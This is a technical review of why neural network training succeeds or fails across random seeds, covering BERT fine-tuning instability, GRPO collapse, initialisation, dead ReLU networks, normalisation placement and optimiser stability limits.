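BERT's developers found that fine-tuning its large version, which has 340 million weights, was unreliable on small data sets, so they repeated it several times and kept the best result. Many others did the same. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues measured the problem in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), using 2,100 runs on four tasks. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the 2,048 weights in the new output layer, which make up 0.0006% of the total.

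On the three smaller tasks, some runs scored about the same as a model that always gives the most common answer. Scores fell into two clear groups on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, and on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The standard deviation was 6.9 percentage points on RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples, but only 0.28 on a set of 67,000 film-review sentences. Starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in scores.

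One set of starting weights came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. The same weights could be tested on every task because the output layer has the same shape for each, so a given seed always produces the same weights. This result doesn't show that some seeds are better in general. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) compared five seeds, including the popular 42, on 13 tasks and found that none was consistently best.

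### Competing explanations

Researchers at first blamed failed fine-tuning runs on small data sets or on *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*.

In one study, researchers cut three data sets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT from 25 seeds on each. With the usual three epochs, many more runs failed than on the full data sets. But three epochs of 1,000 examples are only about 190 steps. When the researchers trained for as many steps as on the full data sets, only one of the 75 runs failed, so the small data sets had caused failures mainly by making training shorter.

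In failed fine-tuning runs, BERT did forget what it had learned in pretraining, but mostly in its top layers. Restoring the pretrained weights in about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to bring back its ability to predict text. The models also hadn't learned the new task, since their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives each of two answers a probability of one half. Forgetting was therefore probably a side effect of the failure.

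Mosbach and colleagues found a more direct sign of failure in the gradients. In a failed run, the gradients were large in the top layers but almost zero in the lower ones, so most of the network hardly changed. This problem is called *vanishing gradients*. In a successful run, the gradients were small for the first 70 steps but ended nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run.

The optimiser contributed to these failures. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Both averages start at zero, and the second takes much longer to reach a realistic value, which makes the early steps too large. The original version of Adam corrects for this by using

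learning rate at step t = η × √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the two averages change. With the common values of 0.9 and 0.999, the correction multiplies the learning rate by 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. BERT's developers left it out, and popular software libraries copied their version. Step 10 was therefore about 6.5 times too large. Three epochs on RTE take about 470 steps at their batch size, and even the last of these was 1.6 times too large.

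Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, ran Adam with and without bias correction from 50 seeds. Without the correction, 48% of the runs on RTE scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. The correction greatly reduced the variation between seeds on all four tasks they tried.

### The remedy

Mosbach and colleagues recommend restoring the correction, keeping the learning rate small and training for 20 epochs instead of three. They tested this recipe with 25 seeds on each of three tasks. The third task, CoLA, is to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and guessing scores 0.

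| Task | Original recipe: mean score (standard deviation) | New recipe: mean score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The original recipe's standard deviation on RTE looks modest only because most runs failed. Their mean accuracy was below the 53% that a model gets by always giving the more common answer. The new recipe's standard deviation of 2.7 points amounts to seven or eight of the 278 test questions. Runs that fit the training data equally well can still differ by that much on new examples.

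Zhang and colleagues found that longer training could eventually make up for the missing correction. They also replaced between one and six of BERT's top layers with random weights before fine-tuning, because they suspected these layers were too specialised for the pretraining task. With the correction in place both before and after this change, mean accuracy on 1,000 examples of one task rose from 52.2% to 66.4%, and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 to 0.6. The explanations may describe one sequence of events, in which oversized early steps damage the top layers, the damaged layers pass little gradient to the layers below, and a short run ends before it can recover. Neither group tested that whole sequence directly.

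### Fine-tuning since BERT

The problem persists when data is scarce. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, on one version of RTE with five seeds. They report a mean accuracy of 69.6% and a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Two runs at 47.3% and three at 84.5% would give these figures. A model that always gives the rarer answer scores about 47%, so two of the five runs probably failed completely. On a much larger set of question pairs, the standard deviation was 0.07 points.

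Newer models can fail in the same way. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) describes bimodal results in a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on about 700 examples of a larger model's answers. It used only three to six seeds per setup, too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), about four of ten runs on the hardest task scored near 0.09 and the rest near 0.80. A test for bimodality gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

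The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in that work. The choice of which batch of a base model's recorded attempts to use for training accounted for much more. So when a model trains on its own attempts, luck in sampling them can matter more than the starting weights or the order of the data. In reinforcement learning, this sampling happens again at every step.

### Why luck compounds in reinforcement learning

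In ordinary fine-tuning, every run trains on the same examples, however well it is doing. In reinforcement learning, a model that happens to succeed early becomes more likely to succeed again, which gives it more successes to learn from. A model with no early successes may keep failing and have little to learn from.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed early on how much the seed can affect results. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms, with p = 0.0016 for the difference between them. That figure probably overstates the evidence, because scores from different points in one run aren't independent, and because ten runs can be split into two groups of five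 in 126 ways. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often they do.

Many language models now learn from questions whose answers a program can mark right or wrong. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of G answers to each question and gives answer i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

Here rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. When each answer is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of this is

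(1 − q)ᴳ + qᴳ

| Success rate q | No signal, 8 answers | No signal, 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 2% | 85% | 27% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |

At a success rate of 1%, a training step with 16 groups of eight has a 28% chance of giving no signal. If a few lucky answers raise the rate to 2%, the share of groups that give a signal nearly doubles, from 8% to 15%. Two runs with the same recipe can therefore quickly develop different success rates. Questions in a real set vary in difficulty, so some may give a signal even when the average success rate is very low or very high.

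A better starting point makes the outcome depend less on luck. In *WinDOM* (2026), reinforcement learning failed when applied directly to a 2-billion-weight model that had to locate items on a computer screen. Badly formatted answers dominated the early rewards, and accuracy never passed 30%. When the models were first fine-tuned on examples, the best one's three seeds had accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

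Other recipes that work can also be steady:

- In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of a model with 35 billion weights succeeded on 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8% of familiar kinds of task.
- In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged between 49.5% and 50.2% on mathematics tests.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code and reports standard deviations of at most 0.5 points with 32 billion weights and about 0.7 to 1.0 with 7 billion.
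- The runs in *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) varied much more, with a mean of 72% and a standard deviation of 12 points on one test.

Three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. Most published recipes are ones that worked, so they may make reinforcement learning look more reliable than it is.

### Loss of variety

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied, because rewarded solutions become more likely and may crowd out other correct ones. Researchers can look for this by comparing how often a single answer is right with how often at least one of many is. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs solved 7.6% to 8.7% of competition problems with one answer, and 43.3% to 47.8% with 256 answers. The run that solved the fewest problems with one answer solved the most with 256, which suggests a trade-off, but three runs are too few to establish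 one.

Giving more credit to rare correct solutions raised the 256-answer score by 2.3 to 4.4 points in all three seeds, but had no consistent effect on the single-answer score. This is indirect evidence that ordinary GRPO had been suppressing useful alternative solutions.

### Collapse

Some runs improve and then lose what they gained. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) followed about 100 short stretches of training on programming tasks across five seeds. In 36% of the stretches that used an older algorithm and 38% of those that used GRPO, the share of programs that passed their tests ended more than 20 percentage points below its peak.

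Some collapses result from the training settings rather than chance. To save time, many systems generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while the current one keeps training. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) refreshed that copy every S training steps and varied S and the learning rate η. In two models with 1 and 3 billion weights, every run collapsed when S × η was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and none did when it was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less. The collapses came after about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η steps, or 32 steps at the highest learning rate and 320 at the lowest. Lowering the learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, so a long period of improvement doesn't prove that a run is safe.

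They then repeated eight settings of the larger model with three seeds each. All 12 runs below the limit remained stable for 500 steps, while all 12 above it collapsed. The three collapsed runs at each learning rate failed at the same refresh of the copy. Another seed would not prevent collapse above the limit, because the probability of success there is close to zero.

Even an up-to-date copy of the model can behave differently from the one in training. Developers usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. The two programs round and add numbers differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The problem is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which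 subnetworks process the token.

A mismatch on one token can cause a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens whose probability was above 0.4 in the sampling program but about 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. Strictly filtering out such data prevented collapse, while other fixes delayed it by only a few steps. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists further remedies, including reweighting tokens by the ratio of the two probabilities, using the same subnetworks in training as in sampling, and replacing BF16 with a more precise 16-bit format. Rounding is only part of the cause. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch grows during training, and repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it under control.

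### Muon and AdamW in agent training

An *agent* is a model that takes many actions in a row. It often gets a reward only at the end, so early successes can be especially rare. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to complete household tasks in a text-based game. They compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each change more evenly over the directions of a weight matrix. The main comparison used a model with 0.5 billion weights and five seeds per setting.

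AdamW worked only in a narrow range of learning rates. The table shows the mean share of tasks solved late in training with GRPO and with GiGPO, a GRPO variant that also gives credit to individual actions.

| AdamW learning rate | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.5% | 34.5% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.7% | 28.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 0% |

GiGPO's success rate fell by more than half at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and to zero at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Chance mattered most at a slightly lower rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, where individual runs solved between 2.6% and 62.8% of the tasks. The best of these runs beat every run at the safer rate, although their average was lower.

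Muon remained stable at a nominal learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The share of tasks it solved was 11 percentage points higher than AdamW's at 1 × 10⁻⁶ with GRPO, and 24 points higher with GiGPO. The 95% interval for the GRPO difference runs from −3 to 25 points, so that result alone doesn't establish a benefit, but pooling three training methods gave stronger evidence that Muon did better (p = 0.004).

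Much of Muon's advantage seems to come from its larger steps. The two optimisers' learning rates aren't directly comparable, but Muon's changes to the main weight matrices were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. Muon solved 65.6% of the tasks and AdamW 38.4%, but when Ruan and colleagues scaled Muon's changes down to roughly AdamW's size, Muon solved 25.5%. The scaling also changed how step size varied between layers, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size. With a model of 3 billion weights and a better-tuned AdamW, the two optimisers performed almost equally well.

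## Which choices of initialisation and architecture make training reliable?

Some starting weights are so bad that no optimiser can train the network from them. In a deep network, the signal from the input can fade or explode before it reaches the output, and so can the gradient on its way back. Good starting weights and a few changes to the architecture prevent this. Even then, some networks that train smoothly fail to learn the task with some random seeds.

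### Signal size from layer to layer

Take a unit with n inputs. The number n is its *fan-in*. Before any cut at zero, the unit computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with its offset starting at zero. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v, the cross terms average out, which leaves

mean of y² = n × v × mean of x²

The unit then applies the cut at zero, called *ReLU*. Since y is as likely to be negative as positive, ReLU removes half of the mean square. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal's mean square by

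n × v / 2

If each layer multiplies the mean square of the signal by 0.9, only about 0.5% of it is left after 50 layers. With a factor of 1.1, the mean square grows to 117 times its original size. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derived this factor and proposed setting the variance of the weights to v = 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to each unit, which makes the factor exactly 1.

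The gradient follows a similar rule as it travels backwards. Active units pass it back unchanged and inactive units block it, which again halves its mean square. If each unit feeds n′ units in the next layer (its *fan-out*), each layer multiplies the gradient's mean square by n′ × v / 2. When neighbouring layers differ in width, no single value of v can make both the forward and backward factors 1. He and colleagues show that setting either factor to 1 is enough, because the errors in the other mostly cancel across layers, leaving only the ratio of the widths at the network's two ends.

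Both the forward and backward directions matter because the gradient for a weight is its input multiplied by the gradient at the unit it feeds. If either is very small, the weight hardly changes.

An older rule, published by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio in 2010, sets v = 2/(n + n′), but its derivation ignores the ReLU's cut at zero. When the widths are equal, the rule gives v = 1/n, so the signal's mean square halves at every layer of a ReLU network. Kaiming He and colleagues compared the two rules on image classifiers. With 22 layers both worked, though the error began to fall sooner with the He rule. With 30 layers the He rule still worked, but under the Glorot rule the gradients vanished and training stalled completely. Halving the mean square at each layer shrinks the signal's amplitude about 2,000-fold over 22 layers and about 33,000-fold over 30.

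Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, counted how many epochs networks needed to reach 20% accuracy on handwritten digits, where guessing gives 10%. Networks that started with the right variance reached it quickly even with 100 layers, but small errors in the variance made training much harder. At the time, the popular library Keras drew its "He normal" weights from a bell curve cut off at two standard deviations. The cut reduces the variance to about 77% of the intended value. This loss compounds with each layer, so after 50 layers the mean square of the activations falls to about three millionths of its original value.

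The He rule keeps the signal's mean square constant only on average over random starts. In any one network, each layer multiplies the mean square by a random factor around 1. For normally distributed weights and layers of n units, this factor has a variance of 5/n, so its square averages 1 + 5/n. Over L layers the factors multiply, and the square of their product averages (1 + 5/n)ᴸ, which is about 11 for 50 layers of 100 units. A typical start then keeps only about 30% of the mean square, and rare starts with much larger signals bring the average of the product back up to 1.

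Hanin and Rolnick prove that this variation grows exponentially with the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers. They tested the prediction on five designs, averaging each measurement over 100 runs. Three designs combined 10-unit and 30-unit layers in different orders, one used 15 units in every layer, and one used 20. The first four have the same sum at a given depth, because a 10-unit layer and a 30-unit layer together contribute 2/15, as do two 15-unit layers. These four took about equally long to start learning. The 20-unit design has a smaller sum and started learning sooner at every depth. Width has to grow in proportion to depth to keep the sum constant.

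### Networks that start dead

A signal can also disappear completely. If every unit in a layer has a negative sum, the layer outputs only zeros, and every later layer does too if the offsets are zero.

For one fixed, non-zero input, this probability is easy to calculate. Flipping the signs of all a unit's weights flips the sign of its sum, and both versions are equally likely if the weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero. The unit is therefore off half the time. All N units in a layer are off with probability 2⁻ᴺ, and the signal survives L layers with probability

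(1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᴸ

| Width N | Survival through 10 layers | Survival through 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | almost 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 96% | 68% |
| 16 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Extra depth lowers the odds and extra width raises them. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, prove that these odds are also a lower bound on the chance that the network responds to any input at all. Their upper bound for ten layers of two units each is much higher, at 56%, but in their simulations the true probability approached the lower bound as networks grew deeper and wider.

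A dead network can't recover, because the gradients are zero for all the weights that would need to change. Training can adjust only its final offset, so the network learns to give the same output for every input. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, trained a ten-layer network of width 2 on the function |x|, which a single hidden layer of two units can compute exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Over 90% of their 1,000 runs ended with a constant output. The formula gives 92% for the network's nine hidden layers. In simulated ten-layer networks, about 60% started dead at width 3, over 10% at width 5 and under 1% at width 10.

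They calculate that a width of log₂(L/δ) keeps the chance of a dead start below δ. For a 1% chance, that means 10 units per layer in a 10-layer network and 14 in a 100-layer network. Avoiding complete loss of the signal therefore takes much less width than keeping its size steady.

A network can also start with some working units but too few for its task. Shin and Karniadakis (2019), in *Trainability of ReLU networks and Data-dependent Initialization*, define *trainability* as the probability that enough units can work, and prove that it is a ceiling on the success probability. Suppose a network with one hidden layer has N units, each dead with probability q, and the task needs at least m of them. Its trainability is

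Σ (N choose j) × (1 − q)ʲ × qᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from m to N

A network needs at least two working units to fit |x|, so m = 2. If a unit's weight w and offset b both start as random draws from the same bell curve, there is a one in four chance that b is below −|w|, which leaves the unit off for every input between −1 and 1. In a network with only two units, both work with probability (3/4)² = 9/16, so at least 7/16 of runs (about 44%) fail with any optimiser. Shin and Karniadakis also trained 1,000 networks at each of several widths. The success rate rose with width but stayed below the probability that at least two units start out working, because a network with enough working units can still get stuck in other ways.

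Starting the offsets at zero keeps every unit in a single hidden layer working but puts all their bends at the same point. When Shin and Karniadakis fitted a wavy curve with 500 units initialised this way, the network matched it near zero but not further out. Random offsets gave a better fit, even though only about 375 of the units worked at the start. Their own method, which places the bends near the training examples, gave the best fit.

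Dead starts are practically impossible in networks with hundreds of units per layer, so they can't explain, for example, why Jesus and colleagues' classifiers with 100 or 200 units per layer diverged. But units can also stop responding during training. *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die* (Douglas and Yu, 2018) reports that in trained image classifiers, units in layers without skip connections around them were generally active less than half the time, and that activity tended to fall towards the output.

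### Residual connections

A *residual connection* adds a block's input to its output, where a block is one or more layers:

new x = x + η × f(x)

Here f is the block and η is a fixed scale, often 1. If the block outputs only zeros, x passes through unchanged. Rister and Rubin point out that residual connections prevent a dead layer from cutting off the signal to all later layers, although units can still die.

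The gradient can bypass the blocks in a similar way. If x is a single number, each block multiplies the gradient by 1 + η × f′(x), where f′ is the slope of f. Expanding the product of these factors over all the blocks gives a sum in which one term is always 1. This term corresponds to the path that skips every block, and it doesn't shrink with depth.

The additions can make the signal too large instead. If a block's output is as large as its input and unrelated to it, adding it with a scale of 1 doubles the signal's mean square. Over 50 such blocks, the mean square grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵. In the networks that Hanin and Rolnick analysed, the signal grows exponentially with the sum of the scales. Giving each of L blocks a scale of 1/L keeps that sum at 1 at any depth.

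They tested this with blocks only five units wide, comparing a constant scale of 1 with scales that shrank from block to block. With a constant scale, the signal exploded and deeper networks had trouble starting to learn. Scales that shrank fast enough kept the signal bounded and made deep networks much easier to train. In an ordinary network of that width, the signal from a given input would pass through 50 layers without becoming zero only 20% of the time. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that once the average signal size is under control, residual networks avoid the exponential variation in size that affects ordinary ones, so a residual network can be both deep and narrow.

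### Normalisation and its placement

*Normalisation* rescales signals to a standard size during every forward pass. For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the average over the current batch of examples, then divides by the standard deviation. Layer normalisation does the same over all the units in a layer, separately for each example or token. With either method, it no longer matters much if a layer shrinks its signal by 10%, because the next normalisation restores the signal's size.

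Batch normalisation also prevents dead networks. It makes each unit's sums average zero over the batch, so some of them must be positive unless they are all identical. Lu, Yanhui Su and Karniadakis found in *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) that batch normalisation avoided the collapse to a constant, while weight normalisation, which rescales the weights rather than the signals, did not. But Rister and Rubin found in simulations that batch normalisation kept networks alive without increasing the share of examples that got through. They increased that share by checking each layer on the data before training and flipping the signs of all its weights if it had silenced more than half of the remaining examples.

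In a residual network, normalisation can go after each addition or before each block:

after: new x = Norm(x + f(x))

before: new x = x + f(Norm(x)), with one more Norm at the very end

The original 2017 transformer used the first arrangement, while many later language models, including GPT-2 and Llama, use the second. To calculate how they differ at the start of training, assume that normalised signals have a mean square of 1, and that each block's output has the same size and is unrelated to its input.

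With normalisation after the addition, the sum has a mean square of 2, so Norm divides it by √2. It also divides the gradient by √2, including the part that bypasses the block. The gradient on the direct path therefore loses half of its mean square at every block, and after 50 blocks only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the original mean square is left. Nearly all the gradient that reaches the early layers has to come through the blocks.

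With normalisation before each block, the direct path runs unchanged to the final Norm. Each block adds 1 to the signal's mean square, which grows from 1 to 51 over 50 blocks. The final Norm divides the signal by the square root of 51, so the direct path keeps 1/51 of its mean square, or about 2%.

This matters if the blocks pass gradients back poorly. Suppose each block passes back only 80% of the mean square needed to keep the total constant. With normalisation after the addition, every block multiplies the gradient's mean square by (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, which again leaves 0.5% after 50 blocks. With normalisation before the block, the factor at block l is 1 + 0.8/l, and about half of the mean square remains once the final Norm is included. However, later blocks then have less influence, since the fiftieth adds a mean square of 1 to a signal whose mean square is already 50.

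The calculation covers only the start of training and doesn't predict a success rate. Normalising the queries and keys inside attention, or adding learnable gains, addresses loss spikes that occur later, in runs that had been going well.

### Inferring the rule of a cellular automaton

Networks with sound signals and gradients can still fail to learn. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested this on variants of the Game of Life. Each rule gives a cell's next state in 18 situations (a live or dead cell with zero to eight live neighbours), so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. They trained on half of the rules and tested on the other half.

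In the main test, a network saw eight frames of an 8-by-8 grid that changed under an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight. The prediction counted only if all 512 cells were right. The frames it saw always contained the necessary evidence. For each cell, the network had to find an earlier cell in the same situation and copy what happened to it one frame later. A network that ignored the evidence scored 4.1%.

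Guo and Liu trained standard transformers of four sizes with three seeds each:

| Width and depth | Weights | Scores of the three seeds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 2 layers | 0.17 million | 17.8%, 28.6%, 31.2% | 25.8% |
| 128, 4 layers | 0.92 million | 92.6%, 76.4%, 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 192, 6 layers | 2.9 million | 49.0%, 4.1%, 58.9% | 37.3% |
| 256, 8 layers | 6.6 million | 4.1%, 84.7%, 69.2% | 52.7% |

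At each of the two largest sizes, one run in three stayed at the floor. Guo and Liu had predicted that accuracy would rise steadily with width, but it didn't. The stuck runs only partly explain this, because without them the two largest sizes would average 54% and 77%, still below the 85.6% of the 128-wide network. Width and depth increased together and the main runs all used the same learning rate, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of width. Some runs also stopped before the network had finished learning. In a separate run with five times as many steps, the first seed at width 192 reached 88%.

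Every run that left the floor did so within 18,000 steps, and the others were still stuck after 200,000. One seed at width 256 left the floor in the normal run but got stuck in a separate, longer one, so the seed alone didn't determine the outcome.

Storing each situation together with its outcome made the difference. Attention compares a *query* with stored *keys* and reads out the *values* attached to the matching ones. In a standard transformer, a situation and its outcome are one frame apart, and the model has to learn to connect them. One of Guo and Liu's alternatives, with just 2,625 weights, takes each key from one frame and its value from the next, so a match immediately returns the outcome. Another, with 3,798 weights, uses a small filter that reads two successive frames at once. Both were perfect on all three seeds.

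These small networks differ from the standard ones in other ways, such as having built-in filters that detect a cell's situation. Guo and Liu therefore ran a more controlled test on one network of 144,050 weights. They varied which frames its stored memories combined and kept the starting weights the same for a given seed. With memories of single frames, the mean score was 87.9%, or 15.6% without information about position. Every combination that included two successive frames averaged at least 99.8%, with or without that information, and none of these 18 runs failed. By the Wilson formula, 18 successes in 18 runs are compatible with a success probability as low as 82%, while three in three would be compatible with one as low as 44%.

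The standard transformer improved just as much when each token also included its cell's 3-by-3 neighbourhood from the previous frame. At the smallest size, this change added 704 weights and raised the mean from 25.8% to 99.9%.

Storing the pairs wasn't enough to make networks reliable on a harder test, in which the needed situation never appeared in the frames and the network had to infer its outcome from a related one. The 2,625-weight transformer scored between 16% and 59%, depending on the seed. A version of the filter-based transformer that read its memory four times instead of once scored at least 98.7% on every seed.

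### Stable training and finding the right circuit

Standard transformers of all four sizes learned the Game of Life perfectly on every seed when it was the only rule, so the stuck transformers had no general difficulty with training. Signals and gradients must have been getting through, and the stuck runs probably lacked the circuit that connects situations to outcomes. Guo and Liu conclude from their experiments on position that structure makes training more reliable but does not make the model more capable.

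Building structure into a network helps when it supplies the structure the network lacks. A small transformer that encoded positions only by their order in one long sequence got 39% of Game of Life predictions right, and 95% of its errors were on the border cells, where the grid wraps around. Encoding rows and columns separately raised its score to 100%. On unfamiliar rules, the same change didn't help a network of that size, which scored below 18% with or without it, because the network still had to learn to pair situations with outcomes.

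Stable training doesn't ensure a good result. Kaiming He and colleagues' initialisation rule allowed their 30-layer classifier to converge, but its error rate was 38.6%, compared with 33.8% for a 14-layer version.

Both kinds of failure can leave the loss at the level of a simple guess, so the loss curve may not distinguish them. Gradients are more informative. In the failed BERT runs, they were almost zero in the lower layers, which suggests a problem with the optimiser, the starting weights or the signal path. If gradients are healthy in every layer and the run is still stuck, better initialisation is less likely to help than different data or an architecture with the missing operation built in.

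Some changes could help both by making training steadier and by making a useful arrangement easier to find. Oskin's fixed rotation may have done either, and we can't tell which from the success counts. Extra width keeps signals steadier and gives a network more chances of a lucky unit, so even if the success rate rises with width, we can't tell which problem the narrower networks had.

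## How does the choice of optimiser change the odds?

Two optimisers can start from the same weights and data and end at different weights. The choice of optimiser can change how fast a run learns, how good its final score is, and whether it succeeds. These effects are easy to confuse. If training is short, a faster optimiser will produce more successful runs, even if the slower one's runs would eventually have succeeded.

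### SGD, Adam and Muon

All three optimisers combine the current gradient with earlier ones, which reduces the noise from any single batch. The combined gradient is called *momentum*. In SGD with momentum, a weight w with gradient g changes as follows, where the arrow means "becomes":

m ← βm + g

w ← w − ηm

Momentum with β = 0.9 eventually makes steps ten times as large if the gradient stays the same, and mostly cancels out gradients that keep changing sign.

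Adam also tracks the average squared gradient, v. Leaving out its correction for the first steps, the rule is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η × m / (√v + ε)

Dividing by √v makes steps for weights with small gradients about as large as steps for weights with large gradients. AdamW adds weight decay to this rule.

Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix W with a gradient matrix G. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, writes its rule as

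B ← μB + G

W ← W − ηγ × orthogonalise(B)

Here γ is a fixed number that depends on the matrix's shape. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its *singular value*. Orthogonalising keeps the directions but sets every singular value to 1. If the momentum has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, SGD moves 100 times as far along the first direction as along the third, while Muon moves equally far along all three. Orthogonalising exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, usually five. People normally use Muon only for the matrices in the hidden layers and AdamW for the other weights.

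### When steps are too large

The simplest model of instability is a bowl-shaped loss with a single weight, L = ½hw². The *curvature* h measures how steep the bowl's sides are. The gradient is hw, so a step of plain gradient descent gives

new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The weight approaches the bottom only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so ηh must be less than 2. With a curvature of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05, ηh is 2.5 and 1 − ηh is −1.5. Each step moves the weight to the other side of the bowl and leaves it 1.5 times as far from the bottom. After ten steps it is 58 times as far from the bottom as when it started, and the loss is over 3,000 times as high. Any learning rate below 0.04 would have worked, and 0.02 would have reached the bottom in one step.

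Momentum raises the limit on ηh to 2(1 + β). With β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8, so the run in the example would have converged.

A real network's curvature changes during training. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues showed that when each training step uses all the data, the curvature in the steepest direction typically rises until ηh is about 2, then stays near that level. The loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones. They called this the *edge of stability*.

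Such a run need not diverge if the curvature depends on a second weight u, so that L = ½h(u)w². The gradient for u is then ½h′(u)w², where h′ is the slope of h. Each step therefore pushes u towards lower curvature, and the push grows with the square of w. As the swings in w grow, the curvature falls faster, until ηh drops below 2 and the swings shrink. The run still diverges if the push is too weak or comes too late.

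On a bowl-shaped loss with fixed curvature, a learning rate above the limit fails from almost every starting point. In a network, the curvature also depends on the starting weights and the data order, so some learning rates can work for only some seeds. Ruan and colleagues' results with agents are consistent with this, since their AdamW runs varied most between seeds at learning rates just below those at which results collapsed.

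Adam has a similar limit, but its steps also depend on √v. If v is steady, the weight converges when

ηh / √v < 2(1 + β₁) / (1 − β₁)

The right-hand side is 38 for the usual β₁ of 0.9. With a curvature of 50 and a √v of 0.01, the learning rate must stay below 0.0076. If the gradients shrink tenfold, so does the limit, and a learning rate that was safe can become unstable. Adam partly corrects for this, because an oscillating weight has larger gradients, which raise v and shorten the steps. With β₂ = 0.999, the correction takes on the order of 1,000 steps.

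Muon behaves differently on the bowl. For a single weight, orthogonalising the momentum leaves only its sign, so every step has length η. The weight can't diverge exponentially, but it can't settle much closer to the bottom than η, so Muon needs a falling learning rate to converge precisely.

### Warm-up and larger networks

Many recipes start with a very small learning rate and raise it over the first few hundred or thousand steps, which is called *warm-up*. A common version sets the rate to η × t/T at step t until step T. If the curvature is 200 at the start and later falls to 50, the limit for plain gradient descent rises from 0.01 to 0.04. A constant rate of 0.03 would diverge immediately, although it would be safe later. With a 500-step warm-up to 0.03, the rate doesn't reach 0.01 until step 167, which gives the network time to move somewhere flatter. With Adam, warm-up also keeps steps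 small while v is still a poor estimate. Warm-up can prevent failures at a high learning rate, and the high rate then makes the rest of the run faster.

The best learning rate also depends on the network's size. Suppose a unit has n inputs and Adam changes each of its weights by about η. The changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up and the unit's output changes by about

η × n × average size of an input

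Doubling the width doubles this change, so the learning rate has to halve. If 0.004 is best at a width of 256, the corresponding rate at 4,096 is 0.00025. *Maximal update parametrisation*, or μP, is a set of rules of this kind for every part of a network. Developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use μP to transfer it to a large one.

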